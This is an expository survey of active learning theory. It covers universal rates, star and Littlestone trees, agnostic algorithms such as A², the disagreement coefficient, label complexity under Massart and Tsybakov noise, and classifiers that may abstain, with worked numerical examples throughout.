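*Universal Rates for Active Learning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) works out how fast the error can fall as the number of labels n grows. A class has the uniform rate R(n) if some learner's expected error is at most C·R(cn), with the same constants C and c for every target and distribution. It has the universal rate R(n) if the constants may depend on the target and distribution. For intervals, the best uniform rate is 1/n and the best universal rate is e^(−n), so the number of labels needed to reach error ε on a fixed problem grows with log(1/ε).

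Every class has one of four universal rates. The table compares them with the three passive rates from *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020).

| Structure in the class | Passive rate | Active rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No infinite Littlestone tree | e^(−n) | arbitrarily fast | thresholds on whole numbers |
| Infinite Littlestone tree, no infinite star tree | 1/n | e^(−n) | thresholds and intervals on the real line |
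| Infinite star tree, no infinite VCL tree | 1/n | faster than 1/n, but sometimes only just | halfspaces in two or more dimensions |
| Infinite VCL tree | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow | all classifiers |

Each tree describes a series of rounds in which an opponent presents items and delays choosing the target. The tree is infinite if, whatever the answers, the rounds can continue forever and at every stage some classifier in the class fits all the answers so far.

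- In a **Littlestone tree**, each round presents one item, which may receive either label. Thresholds on the real line allow endless rounds, because there is always another number between the highest 0 and the lowest 1. On whole numbers, one 0 and one 1 leave only finitely many possible cut-offs.
- In a **star tree**, round k presents k items with proposed labels, exactly one of which is wrong. This is a fraud problem that gains an account every round. Intervals don't allow it for ever, because the first item with label 1 leaves only two threshold problems, one for each end, and their combined star number is 4.
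- In a **VCL tree** (for Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone), round k presents k items that may receive any combination of labels. An infinite tree needs such sets of every size, so a class of finite VC dimension can't have one.

The last point recalls the earlier result that active learning is better in the limit for every class of finite VC dimension. Halfspaces are in the third row, even though they allow exponential savings when the data are spread evenly over a sphere, because a universal rate must hold for every distribution, including unfavourable ones. The classification covers learners on noise-free data that fix the number of unlabelled items in advance. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether it also holds for learners that know the distribution.

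### Whether an unverifiable guarantee is any use

Someone who can get only 500 labels might object that these guarantees are useless. We can't tell from the theorems whether 500 is enough for a particular problem, because that depends on the unknown target.

Hanneke accepts that users can't rely on this label count to decide how many labels to request, but he defends it as a guide to designing algorithms. If one algorithm needs fewer labels than another for every target and distribution, it is the better choice, other things being equal, even if nobody can measure its advantage in a particular application. He compares the count to universal consistency, the property that an algorithm eventually learns under every distribution, which also helps people choose methods without predicting how well they will do on a given data set.

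The interval example supports him. Suppose the active learner spends up to 250 of its 500 labels looking for a 1. If it finds one, it uses about 40 more labels to locate the ends of the interval in a pool of a million items. For an interval of width 0.05, its error rate is about two in a million, while a passive learner that uses the same rule on 500 random labels has an error rate of 0.4%. For a width of 0.002, the active learner fails to find a 1 in 61% of cases, but its average error rate is 0.12%, compared with 0.18% for the passive learner. A user with a fixed budget should therefore choose the active method even without knowing the width.

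This reply is weaker for other classes. The general theorems guarantee an advantage only once the budget is large enough, and how large depends on the target, so a general method may do worse than random labelling at 500 labels. The reply also doesn't help a user decide whether the classifier is good enough to use. If all 250 random labels are 0, the user can conclude with 95% confidence only that the interval is at most about 0.012 wide.

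### The cost of an audit

The simplest way to certify a classifier is to test it on new random items. As in the passive baseline, a classifier with an error rate of at least ε labels m such items correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which falls to 0.05 at about m = 3/ε. At 95% confidence, a test with no errors therefore certifies an error rate below 5% with 59 labels, below 1% with 299 and below 0.1% with 2,995. A test that allows one error needs about 4.7/ε labels.

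The number doesn't depend on the hypothesis class or on how the classifier was trained, so it also applies to an audit of a reward model (a model that scores another system's outputs) if each verdict is either right or wrong. The items must be new and randomly drawn. Labels from the learner's own binary search don't count, because those items cluster near the two ends of the interval.

In the example with a width of 0.05 and ε = 0.001, the passive learner needs about 4,750 labels to train and 3,000 for the audit, so the audit raises the total by less than two thirds. The active learner needs 46 labels to train, and the same audit takes 65 times as many.

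An auditor who chooses the items needs fewer labels. If the learner has returned the empty interval, 999 items spaced 0.001 apart are enough to rule out every interval wider than 0.001. This is about a third of the labels a random audit needs, but the number still grows with 1/ε. The method also works only if the expert's rule is an interval, whereas the random audit is valid for any rule. The active learner's proof, which takes almost no extra labels after it finds a 1, depends on the same assumption. If the expert assigns 1 to items in two separate intervals, the learner may find one of them, locate its ends precisely and certify a classifier that misses the other. A random audit would probably expose the mistake.

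## When no classifier in the class is perfect

If an expert labels items in two separate intervals as 1, no single interval matches all her labels. The same problem arises when her rule is in the class but she sometimes makes mistakes. Both are examples of the agnostic case, in which the learner knows only that the best classifier in the class has error at most ν.

Binary search can fail badly when no threshold is perfect. Suppose items lie evenly between 0 and 1, and the expert labels everything above 0.2 as 1, except for the items between 0.45 and 0.55, which she labels 0. The best cut-off is 0.2, with an error rate of 10%. Binary search starts with the item at 0.5, gets a 0 and looks only at larger items from then on. It ends with a cut-off of 0.55, which mislabels every item between 0.2 and 0.45, for an error rate of 25%.

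Asking about the item at 0.5 a second time wouldn't help, because this expert always gives the same answer. If an expert instead errs at random on 10% of questions, the chance that all 12 answers in a binary search are right is only 28%. When the kind of expert is unknown, the learner needs to base each decision on the labels of many different items.

### The price of a small bias

Some of this labeling is unavoidable. Matti Kääriäinen proved the first lower bound of this kind in 2006, and Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford added the VC dimension d to it in 2009. The bound holds because it is hard to tell whether a slightly biased coin favors heads or tails.

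This construction reuses the d rare items from the noise-free passive baseline, which the class can label in every possible way, and raises their total probability to 2ν. The expert always labels the one remaining item 0. The expert's answer on each rare item is a biased coin toss that gives 1 with probability either ½ + γ or ½ − γ, and the learner doesn't know which. The best classifier gives every rare item its likelier label, so it is wrong on these items less than half the time and its error rate is below ν.

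Each rare item has probability 2ν/d, so choosing its less likely label raises the error rate by 2γ · 2ν/d. A learner that does this for a quarter of the rare items has an excess error of νγ, which equals ε if we set γ = ε/ν. To keep its excess error at most ε, the learner therefore has to find the likelier label for at least three quarters of the rare items.

Finding which way a coin with bias γ leans takes a number of tosses proportional to 1/γ², as in the comparison of two classifiers with error rates of 10% and 11%. Here 1/γ² is ν²/ε². A label on one rare item gives no information about the others, so even a learner that chooses which items to label needs a number of labels proportional to dν²/ε². A passive learner sees a rare item with probability 2ν, so it has to draw 1/(2ν) times as many items. This gives the passive baseline of dν/ε², up to a constant.

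With d = 100, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the two formulas give 100,000 labels for passive learning and 10,000 for active learning, a ratio of 1/ν.

The formulas leave out constants, but we can calculate them for this construction. The 100 rare items have a total probability of 20%, and the expert gives the likelier label 60% of the time. If the learner gets 11 labels for an item and takes the majority, it is wrong about 25% of the time. So 1,100 labels reduce the average excess error to about 0.01, while a passive learner needs about 5,500. Both numbers are much smaller than the formulas give, and the saving is fivefold rather than tenfold because the rare items make up 2ν of the distribution rather than ν.

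The bound rules out exponential savings once ε is well below ν. For thresholds with ν = 0.05, the term ν²/ε² is only 1 at ε = 0.05, and the learner can still gain a lot from searching. At ε = 0.001 the term is 2,500, whereas noise-free binary search needs about 10 labels. The passive formula gives 51,000 labels at the same accuracy, so the saving is about twentyfold and stays at about that level as ε shrinks further.

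### Discarding classifiers on statistical evidence

Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford published an algorithm for this setting in 2006 and named it A², for Agnostic Active. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) describes it as the first general-purpose agnostic method with a proven improvement over passive learning. It keeps a set of candidate classifiers, as the noise-free methods do, but it discards a candidate only when the evidence against it is too strong to be bad luck:

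1. The learner draws random items from the region of disagreement, which contains the items that at least two candidates label differently, and requests their labels.
2. For each candidate, it works out a range that very probably contains the candidate's error rate on that region.
3. It discards every candidate whose range lies entirely above the range of some other candidate.
4. Once the region has shrunk to half its former probability, the learner starts again with new labels from the smaller region. It stops when the candidates' error rates can differ by at most ε.

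The learner can ignore items outside the region because all the candidates give them the same label. The expert may disagree with that label, but this adds the same amount to every candidate's error rate, so it doesn't change which one is best.

In the example with the odd labels around 0.5, suppose the learner has enough random labels to know the error rate of every threshold to within two percentage points. The range for the best threshold then ends at 14% or lower. Any threshold with a true error rate above 18% has a range that starts above 14%, so the learner discards it. Only thresholds between 0.12 and 0.28 can remain, so the learner requests all later labels from this interval and none from the 10% of items with odd labels. Inside the interval, the expert's labels follow a threshold exactly, so each further halving takes about the same number of labels and the savings are exponential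 again.

A² does much worse when the expert's doubtful labels are close to the best cut-off, as with the teacher whose verdicts vary around the pass mark. The labels in the region are then nearly coin tosses, so it takes a great many of them to shrink the region. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford proved exponential savings for thresholds, and for halfspaces through the origin with items spread evenly over a sphere, but only when the target accuracy is coarse compared with the noise.

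A² has to keep track of every remaining candidate classifier, which is impractical for most classes. In 2007, Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni developed an algorithm that avoids this. It keeps one list of items whose labels it requested and another of items whose labels it inferred. When a new item arrives, the algorithm looks for two classifiers, one that labels the item 1 and one that labels it 0. Each must agree with all the inferred labels and make as few mistakes as possible on the requested ones. If one makes clearly more mistakes than the other, the algorithm infers the label that the better one gives. If they are close, it asks the expert.

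Suppose a learner has requested pass/fail labels for 400 essays. The best rule that passes a new essay makes 40 mistakes on those labels, and the best rule that fails it makes 130, so the learner infers that the new essay passes. If the two rules made 40 and 44 mistakes, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the learner would ask the teacher for the label.

An inferred label is a guess at how the best classifier in the class labels an item, and the expert may disagree with it. In the threshold example, the learner will eventually infer a 1 for the item at 0.5, although the expert would label it 0. This does no harm because, with high probability, the best classifier agrees with all the inferred labels and so is never excluded, and because the inferred labels don't favour any of the remaining classifiers over the others.

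The algorithm needs only a procedure that finds the classifier with the fewest mistakes, subject to constraints. This is computationally hard for many classes, but there are good approximate methods. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) later removed the constraints by weighting the requested labels.

### Where the disagreement coefficient comes from

Hanneke's 2007 bound for A², and the bounds for most of its successors, contain the disagreement coefficient θ. For any radius r, the classifiers within distance r of the best one disagree on some region of the inputs. θ is the largest ratio of that region's probability to r, over the relevant radii.

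For thresholds on evenly spread items, the classifiers within distance r have cut-offs up to r on either side of the best one, so the region where they disagree has probability 2r and θ is 2. For intervals, θ depends on the width w of the best interval. At a radius slightly above w, the classifiers include the empty interval and very short intervals everywhere on the line, so the region contains every item, and its probability divided by the radius is about 1/w. For w = 0.05, θ is 20.

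*Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) starts with the noise-free case, where the role of θ is easiest to see. Suppose the region of disagreement has probability P. Ignoring logarithms, about θd random labels from the region are enough to discard every classifier that is wrong on more than a fraction 1/(2θ) of it. The remaining classifiers are within distance P/(2θ) of the best one. By the definition of θ, they disagree on a region of probability at most θ · P/(2θ) = P/2. So about θd labels halve the region each time, and the learner needs about θd·log(1/ε) labels in total.

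With noise, the halving can stop early. Two classifiers with the same error rate ν can disagree on up to 2ν of the items, so the learner may be left with candidates that far apart, and with a region of disagreement of probability about θν. From then on it works much like a passive learner that doesn't pay for items outside the region. Passive learning needs dν/ε² items, and a share θν of them fall inside the region, which gives a leading term of

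θ · dν²/ε².

Later algorithms achieve a bound of this form. Hanneke's original bound for A² had θ² in place of θ. A² estimates each candidate's error rate over the whole region, but estimating the difference between two candidates that agree on most of the region takes fewer labels.

The factor θ can cancel the entire saving, though in the following example it cancels only part of it. The classifiers are planes through the origin in three dimensions, the items are spread evenly over a sphere, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. In the noisy case, θ depends only on radii above ν + ε, here 0.11, because the learner may be unable to narrow the candidates down any further. Classifiers within distance 0.11 of the best one disagree on about 34% of the items, so θ is about 3.1, and the saving over passive learning falls from tenfold to about threefold.

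In 100 dimensions, almost all of a sphere lies close to any hyperplane through its centre. So for about 99.9% of the items, at least two classifiers within distance 0.11 of the best one disagree, and θ is 9.1. The formula gives about 91,000 labels, compared with 100,000 for passive learning and a lower bound of 10,000.

θ can't make the leading term worse than the passive baseline, because no region has a probability above 1, so θ is at most 1/(ν + ε). But for any class with an infinite star number, some distribution and target push θ up to that limit. The bound then guarantees no saving at all. Hanneke and Yang noted in 2014 that the bounds based on θ were, up to logarithmic factors, the best general ones that anyone had proved before their own paper.

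### Asking about only part of the region

A region of disagreement can be large even if each classifier disagrees with the best one on only a small part of it. In high dimensions, each candidate halfspace disagrees with the best one on a thin slice of items, but the slices point in different directions and together cover a large region. Zhang and Chaudhuri used this observation in 2014 in an approach called confidence-rated querying.

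Their learner first tries to label the pool without the expert's help. For each item, it chooses probabilities of predicting 0, predicting 1 and abstaining. It minimizes total abstention while keeping its predictions from contradicting any remaining candidate on more than a tiny share of the items. The best classifier is one of these candidates, so the predictions rarely contradict it. This minimization is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly for a moderate number of candidates. The learner then requests labels only for the items it abstains on.

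Suppose the items lie on a sphere in 100 dimensions and the remaining candidates are those within distance 0.01 of the best one, meaning they differ from it on at most 1% of items. For about a quarter of the items, at least two candidates disagree on the label. A learner doesn't need to ask about all of these. It can ask only about items in a narrow band around the central candidate's hyperplane, which contains 5.5% of the items, and so request less than a quarter as many labels. Outside the band it uses the central candidate's labels, which differ from any given candidate's on only about 0.01% of all items.

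The method saves almost nothing on intervals compared with asking about the whole region. Suppose the best classifier is the empty interval, and the candidates still include an interval of width 0.1 at every position. Predicting 0 everywhere would contradict each of these intervals on 10% of the items. If the learner tolerates only 1% disagreement, it has to abstain nine times out of ten.

*Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* (Katz-Samuels et al., 2021) treats the choice of items to label as an experimental design problem. Earlier algorithms with guarantees in the agnostic setting sampled uniformly from the region of disagreement. The experimental design approach instead distributes labels across items so that the learner can rule out even the competing classifier that is hardest to rule out with as few labels as possible.

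Suppose the best classifier has 100 rivals, each with an error rate higher by ε = 0.01. Every rival disagrees with the best classifier on the same core group of items, which has a probability of 9%, and on a separate group of its own, which has a probability of 0.5%. The region of disagreement therefore has a probability of 59%. To compare one rival with the best classifier, the learner has to estimate how both perform on the core group and on the rival's own group, and the random error in the estimate depends on how many labels fall in each group.

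- With random labels from the whole distribution, the comparison takes about 950 labels, which is p/ε² for p = 0.095.
- With labels spread evenly over the region of disagreement, it takes about 560, because 59% of the 950 items fall in the region.
- With the best division, 64% of the labels go to the core, which is useful for all 100 comparisons, and the rest are divided among the small groups. This takes about 196 labels.

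These counts leave out constants and the extra labels needed to get all 100 comparisons right at once.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove a bound of γ* + ρ*·log(1/δ). Here ρ* is the number of labels that the best division needs for the hardest single comparison, as in the example, and γ* accounts for making all the comparisons at once. Apart from logarithmic factors in 1/ε and the size of the pool, the bound is never worse than the bounds based on θ, and it can be much smaller. They also construct a problem on which every method that samples evenly from the region of disagreement does poorly, so a better analysis of those methods wouldn't remove the difference.

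The design also helps with a practical problem. Most algorithms add up the risk of error over every classifier separately, which made the formula for 1,000 cut-offs three times too pessimistic in the noise-free case. *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* notes that many practitioners replace this sum with a hand-tuned constant, which is hard to choose before seeing a lot of data. An algorithm that accounts for how much the classifiers overlap doesn't need this sum.

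### A saving for every class

None of these methods removed the extra factor for every class. Hanneke removed it from the leading term in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (2025). He proves that the leading term of the optimal label complexity is always smaller than the passive one by a factor proportional to ν. The passive term is dν/ε², so the optimal term is dν²/ε², which matches the lower bound from the biased coins. For halfspaces in 100 dimensions, the leading term falls from about 91,000 labels to 10,000, up to constants, and the saving no longer depends on a favourable distribution.

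*Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes the 2025 paper's method as adaptively isolating "variance regions" and gradually pruning the class. Hanneke, Wang and Xu use a similar strategy for passive learning, which removes a logarithmic factor that had separated the upper and lower bounds under Tsybakov noise for two decades. Their algorithm looks for pairs of classifiers that have almost the same error rate but disagree on many items. It moves the disputed items into a separate region, repeats the search on the remaining items and learns from each region separately.

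Setting such items aside helps an active learner because it can reduce the lowest error in the class. Suppose two classifiers both have an error rate of 10%, the lowest in the class, and disagree on 12% of the items. On each disputed item exactly one of them is wrong, so the disputed items account for 12 of their 20 percentage points of error. If we remove those items, each classifier is wrong on 4% of the original total, so the lowest error in the class falls from 10% to 4% or less.

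In general, let p be the probability of the items the two classifiers dispute, and suppose the learner sets those items aside only if both classifiers' error rates are within p/10 of the lowest in the class on the remaining items. Each removal then lowers that lowest error rate by at least 0.4p. It starts at ν and can't fall below zero, so the total probability set aside is at most 2.5ν, whatever the class and the distribution. The whole region of disagreement has no such limit, because it includes items that only a clearly worse classifier or a tiny fraction of classifiers dispute.

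With ν = 0.1, the items set aside make up at most a quarter of the distribution. Comparing classifiers on them to within ε takes about d(2.5ν/ε)² labels, which is proportional to dν²/ε² and doesn't depend on θ. On the other items, classifiers that are nearly tied also nearly agree, so the labels there are almost as informative as labels from a reliable expert.

The calculation is only part of a proof. The best classifier overall may do unusually well on the items set aside and rather badly on the rest, so a full algorithm can't simply pick the best classifier on each part. Searching all pairs of classifiers for near ties is also impractical for a rich class.

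### How much noise leaves room for savings

The leading term describes the label count when ε is small enough, but for larger ε the rest of the bound matters, and part of it is unavoidable. The agnostic case includes every noise-free problem, because a classifier with no errors also has an error rate of at most ν, so the lower bound from the fraud problem still applies. For a class with an infinite star number, the learner therefore needs at least about dν²/ε² + 1/ε labels.

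The table compares the larger of these two numbers with the passive baseline for such a class when d = 1 and ε = 0.001. It omits constants and logarithms.

| Best-in-class error ν | Passive labels | Fewest possible active labels | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 times |
| 0.01 | 11,000 | 1,000 | 11 times |
| 0.03 | 31,000 | 1,000 | 31 times |
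| 0.1 | 101,000 | 10,000 | 10 times |
| 0.4 | 401,000 | 160,000 | 2.5 times |

Active learning can reduce the number of labels most at moderate noise, when the best-in-class error is about √(ε/d) and the two parts of the active learner's label count are equal. When there is little noise, both learners use most of their labels to search for a rare item, and choosing the items doesn't help. When there is a lot of noise, both use most of their labels to average out the expert's mistakes, and almost every item is worth asking about.

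The first rows are very different for classes with a small star number. Thresholds, for example, need only about 10 labels at ν = 0, and the saving shrinks as the noise grows.

The passive column is also a worst-case figure. Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas (2025) observe in *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime* that a passive learner can be optimal for the agnostic case and still have more excess error than necessary on easier distributions. This is true of the standard method, which picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the sample. When ν is small, some of an active learner's measured advantage over this method may therefore come from the method's weakness rather than from selection.

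### Competing with the best method on each problem

Price and Zhou's algorithm, from the example with two groups of items, is designed to match the best method for each problem to within a factor of about log N. It also tolerates wrong labels.

The learner gives each classifier a weight. When a label contradicts a classifier, the learner reduces that classifier's weight by a fixed factor instead of discarding the classifier, so the best one can survive some wrong labels. The learner tends to query items on which the weighted vote is nearly even, since either label then reduces the weight of classifiers that hold about half the total.

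The learner can't simply ask about the most divisive item over and over, because an expert who is right about 99% of items may be wrong about that one, like the expert with the odd labels around 0.5. The learner therefore limits how much more often it asks about an item than the item occurs in the data. When most of the weight has gathered on a group of similar classifiers, the learner saves one of them as a finalist and continues with the remaining classifiers. At the end it compares the finalists.

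The advantage grows with the size of the class. In the earlier example with 1,024 classifiers, the best method needs ten labels, but the log N overhead raises the guarantee to about 100, which is no better than sampling evenly from the region of disagreement. With about a million classifiers, the best method needs 20 labels and the guarantee is about 400, ignoring constants, while sampling evenly takes about 50,000 labels to reach the first informative item.

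Price and Zhou's proof that no efficient algorithm can do much better in general reflects the well-known difficulty of choosing tests. Suppose a learner suspects which classifier is correct, and each item's label would rule out some rival classifiers. Finding the smallest set of items that rules out every rival is the set cover problem. Always choosing the item that rules out the most remaining rivals needs at most about ln N times the minimum number of items, and guaranteeing a substantially smaller factor is NP-hard. The limit is on computing time, so a learner with unlimited time could find a better plan and use fewer labels.

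The guarantee applies only when the excess error ε is at least a constant multiple of ν. If the best classifier is wrong on 0.2% of items, a learner that gets within a few multiples of that may be good enough. If it is wrong on 10%, an error rate several times higher is of little use, and the user needs a smaller ε, which requires dν²/ε² labels in the worst case.

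## How savings depend on the kind of label noise

If the only assumption is a bound ν on the best-in-class error, the saving levels off at a factor of about 1/ν as ε shrinks. The saving can keep growing if the best possible classifier is in the class and the expert's errors satisfy a Massart or Tsybakov noise condition. How fast it grows depends on which items the expert is unsure about and how unsure the expert is.

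### Asking again under Massart noise

Suppose the clerk who marks invoices presses the wrong key 10% of the time, which is enough to spoil most 12-question binary searches. Assume for now that her errors are independent, even when she sees the same invoice again. The learner can then ask about each invoice until one answer leads the other by three. This takes 3.7 labels per invoice on average, and the leading answer is wrong once in 730 cases. The whole search takes about 45 labels instead of 12 and succeeds 98% of the time.

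The learner needs more repeated labels per point when the expert is noisier. After m labels of the same point, the correct answer leads by (1 − 2β)m on average, with random variation of about √m. The two are equal at m = 1/(1 − 2β)², which is 4 for β = 0.25 and 25 for β = 0.4. The learner needs a few times more labels than this to be confident. With the same stopping rule and a success rate of at least 95%, the search takes about 120 labels at β = 0.25 and 830 at β = 0.4.

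Noise multiplies the number of labels passive learning needs by only 1/(1 − 2β), because a classifier whose error is ε above the best one's can then disagree with it on more items, and a random sample includes those items more often. At β = 0.4, noise multiplies the passive label count by 5 and the active count by 25, so the factor by which active learning reduces the label count falls to a fifth of its noiseless value.

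Many experts give the same answer when they see the same item twice, and in the usual pool setting a repeated request returns the same label. Hanneke and Yang therefore adapt an idea of Kääriäinen's and ask about different items that probably have the same correct label. They divide the items into cells within which the best classifier is nearly constant, which is possible without knowing that classifier, and take the majority label in each cell. For thresholds, a cell is a narrow stretch of neighbouring invoices. The method relies on the expert's mistakes varying from one item to the next. It would fail with the expert who labels everything between 0.45 and 0.55 as 0, because that expert makes the same mistake on neighbouring items.

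Up to constants, and up to logarithmic factors in the upper bound, Hanneke and Yang prove that the label complexity Λ under Massart noise satisfies

max{ min(s, (1 − 2β)/ε) · β · log(1/δ), d } / (1 − 2β)² ≤ Λ ≤ min{ s, (1 − 2β)d/ε } / (1 − 2β)².

The savings depend on the star number s, as they do without noise. If s is finite, the number of labels needed grows only with powers of log(1/ε). If s is infinite, the upper bound is d/((1 − 2β)ε), the same as the passive baseline. Unlike in the noise-free case, the lower bound also depends on the failure probability δ, because an unlucky run of wrong labels can mislead any learner.

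Ignoring logarithmic factors, for intervals at least 0.1 wide and a target error of ε = 0.001, label noise at β = 0.4 raises the number of labels active learning needs from about 20 to 500. The number passive learning needs rises from 2,000 to 10,000.

### An expert who is unsure near the cut-off

The essay teacher, who passes an essay with probability equal to its quality, is a harder case. For an essay of quality 0.5 + t, the two verdicts differ in probability by 2t, so finding the likelier one takes about 1/(4t²) labels. Halving t quadruples that number. A noise-free binary search uses one label at every step, but here the last step uses about three quarters of all the labels.

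The learner can stop early because putting the mark in the wrong place by t raises the error rate by only t². For ε = 0.01 it has to find the mark to within 0.1, and the last step takes about 25 labels, not counting the extra labels needed for high confidence. For ε = 0.0001 the last step takes about 2,500. The count therefore grows in proportion to 1/ε, and the saving is no longer exponential. A passive learner needs more labels because only a share t of them falls in the strip that matters. It needs about 250 labels for ε = 0.01, which is 10 times as many as the active learner, and about 250,000 for ε = 0.0001, which is 100 times as many.

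The same argument works for any Tsybakov exponent α. A rival worse by ε can dispute a share p of about ε^α of the items, and putting this into the earlier counts of (p/ε)² chosen labels or p/ε² random ones gives

- an active count of about 1/ε^(2−2α),
- a passive count of about 1/ε^(2−α),

and a saving of 1/ε^α.

*Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, an early paper by Rui Castro and Robert Nowak, studies thresholds with an expert of this kind. It gives an algorithm that beats passive learning even though the labels approach coin flips at the threshold, and uses a lower bound to show that the algorithm's rate is near-optimal. *Rates of convergence in active learning* notes that these improvements required the learner to know the noise parameters. It proves that A², which doesn't need to know them, also beats the passive rate under Tsybakov noise whenever the disagreement coefficient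 θ is finite.

Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, also studied smooth boundaries between two regions in higher dimensions. Both active and passive learning need more labels when the boundary is rougher or there are more dimensions, but passive learning still needs about 1/ε^α times as many as active learning. For a moderately rough curve in the plane and α = ½, the active rate is 1/ε^1.5 and the passive rate is 1/ε², or 1,000 and 10,000 labels at ε = 0.01.

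α depends on how many items lie near the boundary and how quickly the expert becomes sure as items move away from it. A teacher with a clear rubric, who is unsure only about essays very close to the pass mark, has a larger α than one whose verdicts vary over the whole range. The exponent also depends on the learner's goal. *Algorithmic Connections Between Active Learning and Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2015) points out that one can measure success by the distance between the estimated and true thresholds instead of by excess error. Finding this teacher's pass mark to within 0.01 takes thousands of labels, even though a mark that is off by 0.1 lowers accuracy by only one percentage point.

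### Spending fewer labels on coin flips

With this teacher, repeated labelling can use thousands of labels on an essay that hardly affects the error rate. Finding the likelier verdict takes about 6 labels for an essay of quality 0.7 and about 2,500 for one of quality 0.51. Yet if the learner got every essay within 0.01 of the pass mark wrong, its error rate would rise by only 0.0002.

Hanneke and Yang's algorithm therefore discards an item if the labels in its cell are still undecided after a set number of requests. It lowers this limit as the sample grows, so the remaining items have progressively less noisy labels. It returns a classifier that agrees with the inferred labels of those items. This classifier makes very few mistakes where the expert is nearly certain and more where the labels are noisier and each mistake adds little to the excess error.

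This way of counting also explains why the problem changes at α = ½. On some items, the expert's chance of answering 1 is about γ above or below one half.

- Settling one of them takes about 1/γ² labels.
- Under Tsybakov noise, they have a total probability of at most about γ^(α/(1−α)).
- Each mistake on them costs about γ, so the learner can afford mistakes on a share ε/γ of all items.
- In a class that contains the fraud problem, the learner has to settle about γ^(α/(1−α)) ÷ (ε/γ) = γ^(1/(1−α))/ε of them.

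At α = ½, the learner requests 1/γ² labels for each of γ²/ε items, a total of 1/ε labels at every noise level. With ε = 0.01, that means 16 items with about 6 labels each at γ = 0.4, or one item with 100 labels at γ = 0.1. When α is below ½, most of the labels go to the nearly undecided items. At α = ¼, the learner needs about 180 labels for the items at γ = 0.4 and 1,000 for the noisiest item worth settling. When α is above ½, most of the labels go to the reliable items, and the learner uses them to search rather than to average out noise.

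Every class has to average out noise, but only some classes have to search item by item. For α below ½, Hanneke and Yang prove that all classes with the same VC dimension d need about d/ε^(2−2α) labels, up to logarithmic factors. For α above ½, their upper bound is

d · (1/ε)^(2−2α) · min(s/d, 1/ε)^(2α−1),

so the star number matters again. If s is infinite, this is d/ε whatever the value of α. At α = ¾ and ε = 0.01, intervals of any width need about 200 labels by this formula, intervals at least 0.1 wide need about 63, and a passive learner needs about 630.

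The table gives the growth rates for d = 1, omitting constants and further logarithms. In the last row, the best possible classifier is in the class, and the only other assumption is that its error rate is at most ν = 0.25. Hanneke and Yang call this benign noise.

| Noise | Passive | Active, finite s | Active, infinite s | Saving at ε = 0.01, finite s | Saving at ε = 0.01, infinite s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
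| Realizable | 1/ε | log(1/ε) | 1/ε | 15 times | none |
| Massart, β = 0.4 | 1/((1 − 2β)ε) | log(1/ε)/(1 − 2β)² | 1/((1 − 2β)ε) | 3 times | none |
| Tsybakov, α = ¾ | 1/ε^1.25 | 1/ε^0.5 | 1/ε | 32 times | 3 times |
| Tsybakov, α = ½ | 1/ε^1.5 | 1/ε | 1/ε | 10 times | 10 times |
| Tsybakov, α = ¼ | 1/ε^1.75 | 1/ε^1.5 | 1/ε^1.5 | 3 times | 3 times |
| Benign, ν = 0.25 | (ν + ε)/ε² | ν²/ε² | ν²/ε² + 1/ε | 4 times | 4 times |

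The last column was the surprising part of Hanneke and Yang's work. Every class of finite VC dimension saves labels for every α strictly between 0 and 1, whereas earlier bounds, which contained θ, gave only the passive rate under Tsybakov noise for classes with an infinite star number. The classes that gain nothing from a perfect expert gain most at α = ½. They gain because noise raises the passive learner's label count faster than theirs, not because they need fewer labels with a noisier expert.

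These results describe how the number of labels grows as ε shrinks. Hanneke and Yang's upper bounds contain logarithms raised to powers as high as four, and the fourth power of log(1/ε) is about 450 at ε = 0.01. At that accuracy, the theorems don't guarantee any of the savings in the Tsybakov rows.

The passive column is better supported since *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026), in which Hanneke and colleagues prove that the best passive count is (d + log(1/δ))/ε^(2−α) up to a constant that depends on the noise parameters. They removed a factor of about log(1/ε^α) from the upper bound. This is 2.3 for α = ½ and ε = 0.01, so the practical difference is small. Their algorithm needs very few rounds of setting disputed items aside (five for a sample of 1,000 per unit of d), and it returns a member of the class, which the best learners in the realizable case can't always do. But it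 needs to know the noise parameters, and the proof assumes a sample larger than d by a factor of 12²⁴ when α = ½. The result doesn't change the active rate.

### Where the close calls lie

Many papers replace the Tsybakov condition with a weaker one, the Bernstein class condition, which requires that any classifier in the class with excess error ε disagrees with the best one on at most about ε^α of the items. Passive learners need the same number of labels under both conditions, up to a logarithmic factor, but Hanneke and Yang show that active learners may need more under the Bernstein class condition.

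Suppose a fraud problem has ten blocks of accounts, each with probability 0.1, and an investigator whose verdicts are right only about 55% of the time on every block. Any two rules in the class differ on at most two blocks, so the weaker condition can hold with α = ½. The learner has to test all ten blocks at about 100 labels each, for a total of about 1,000, which is the passive rate at ε = 0.01. The Tsybakov condition excludes this problem because it allows verdicts this noisy on only about a tenth of the accounts. Active learning saves labels here only if most accounts are easy to classify, because it can then skip them.

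### Letting the classifier abstain

Under Tsybakov noise, the learner uses most of its last labels on items where even the best possible classifier is little better than a random guess. It can avoid this if the final classifier may answer "don't know" for a fixed penalty. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, a random guess has an average penalty of ½, and the penalty for abstaining can be set lower, at ½ − γ (for example, 0.4).

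In the earlier example, two classifiers with error rates of 10% and 11% disagree on 20% of items, and choosing between them with 95% confidence took about 1,080 labels on disputed items. The better one is wrong on 47.5% of the disputed items, which accounts for 9.5 of its 10 percentage points of error. If each abstention counts as 0.4 of an error, a classifier that abstains on all the disputed items has an error of only 8 points there, plus 0.5 points on the rest, for a total of 8.5%. This is lower than the error of either original classifier, and the learner doesn't have to find out which of them is better.

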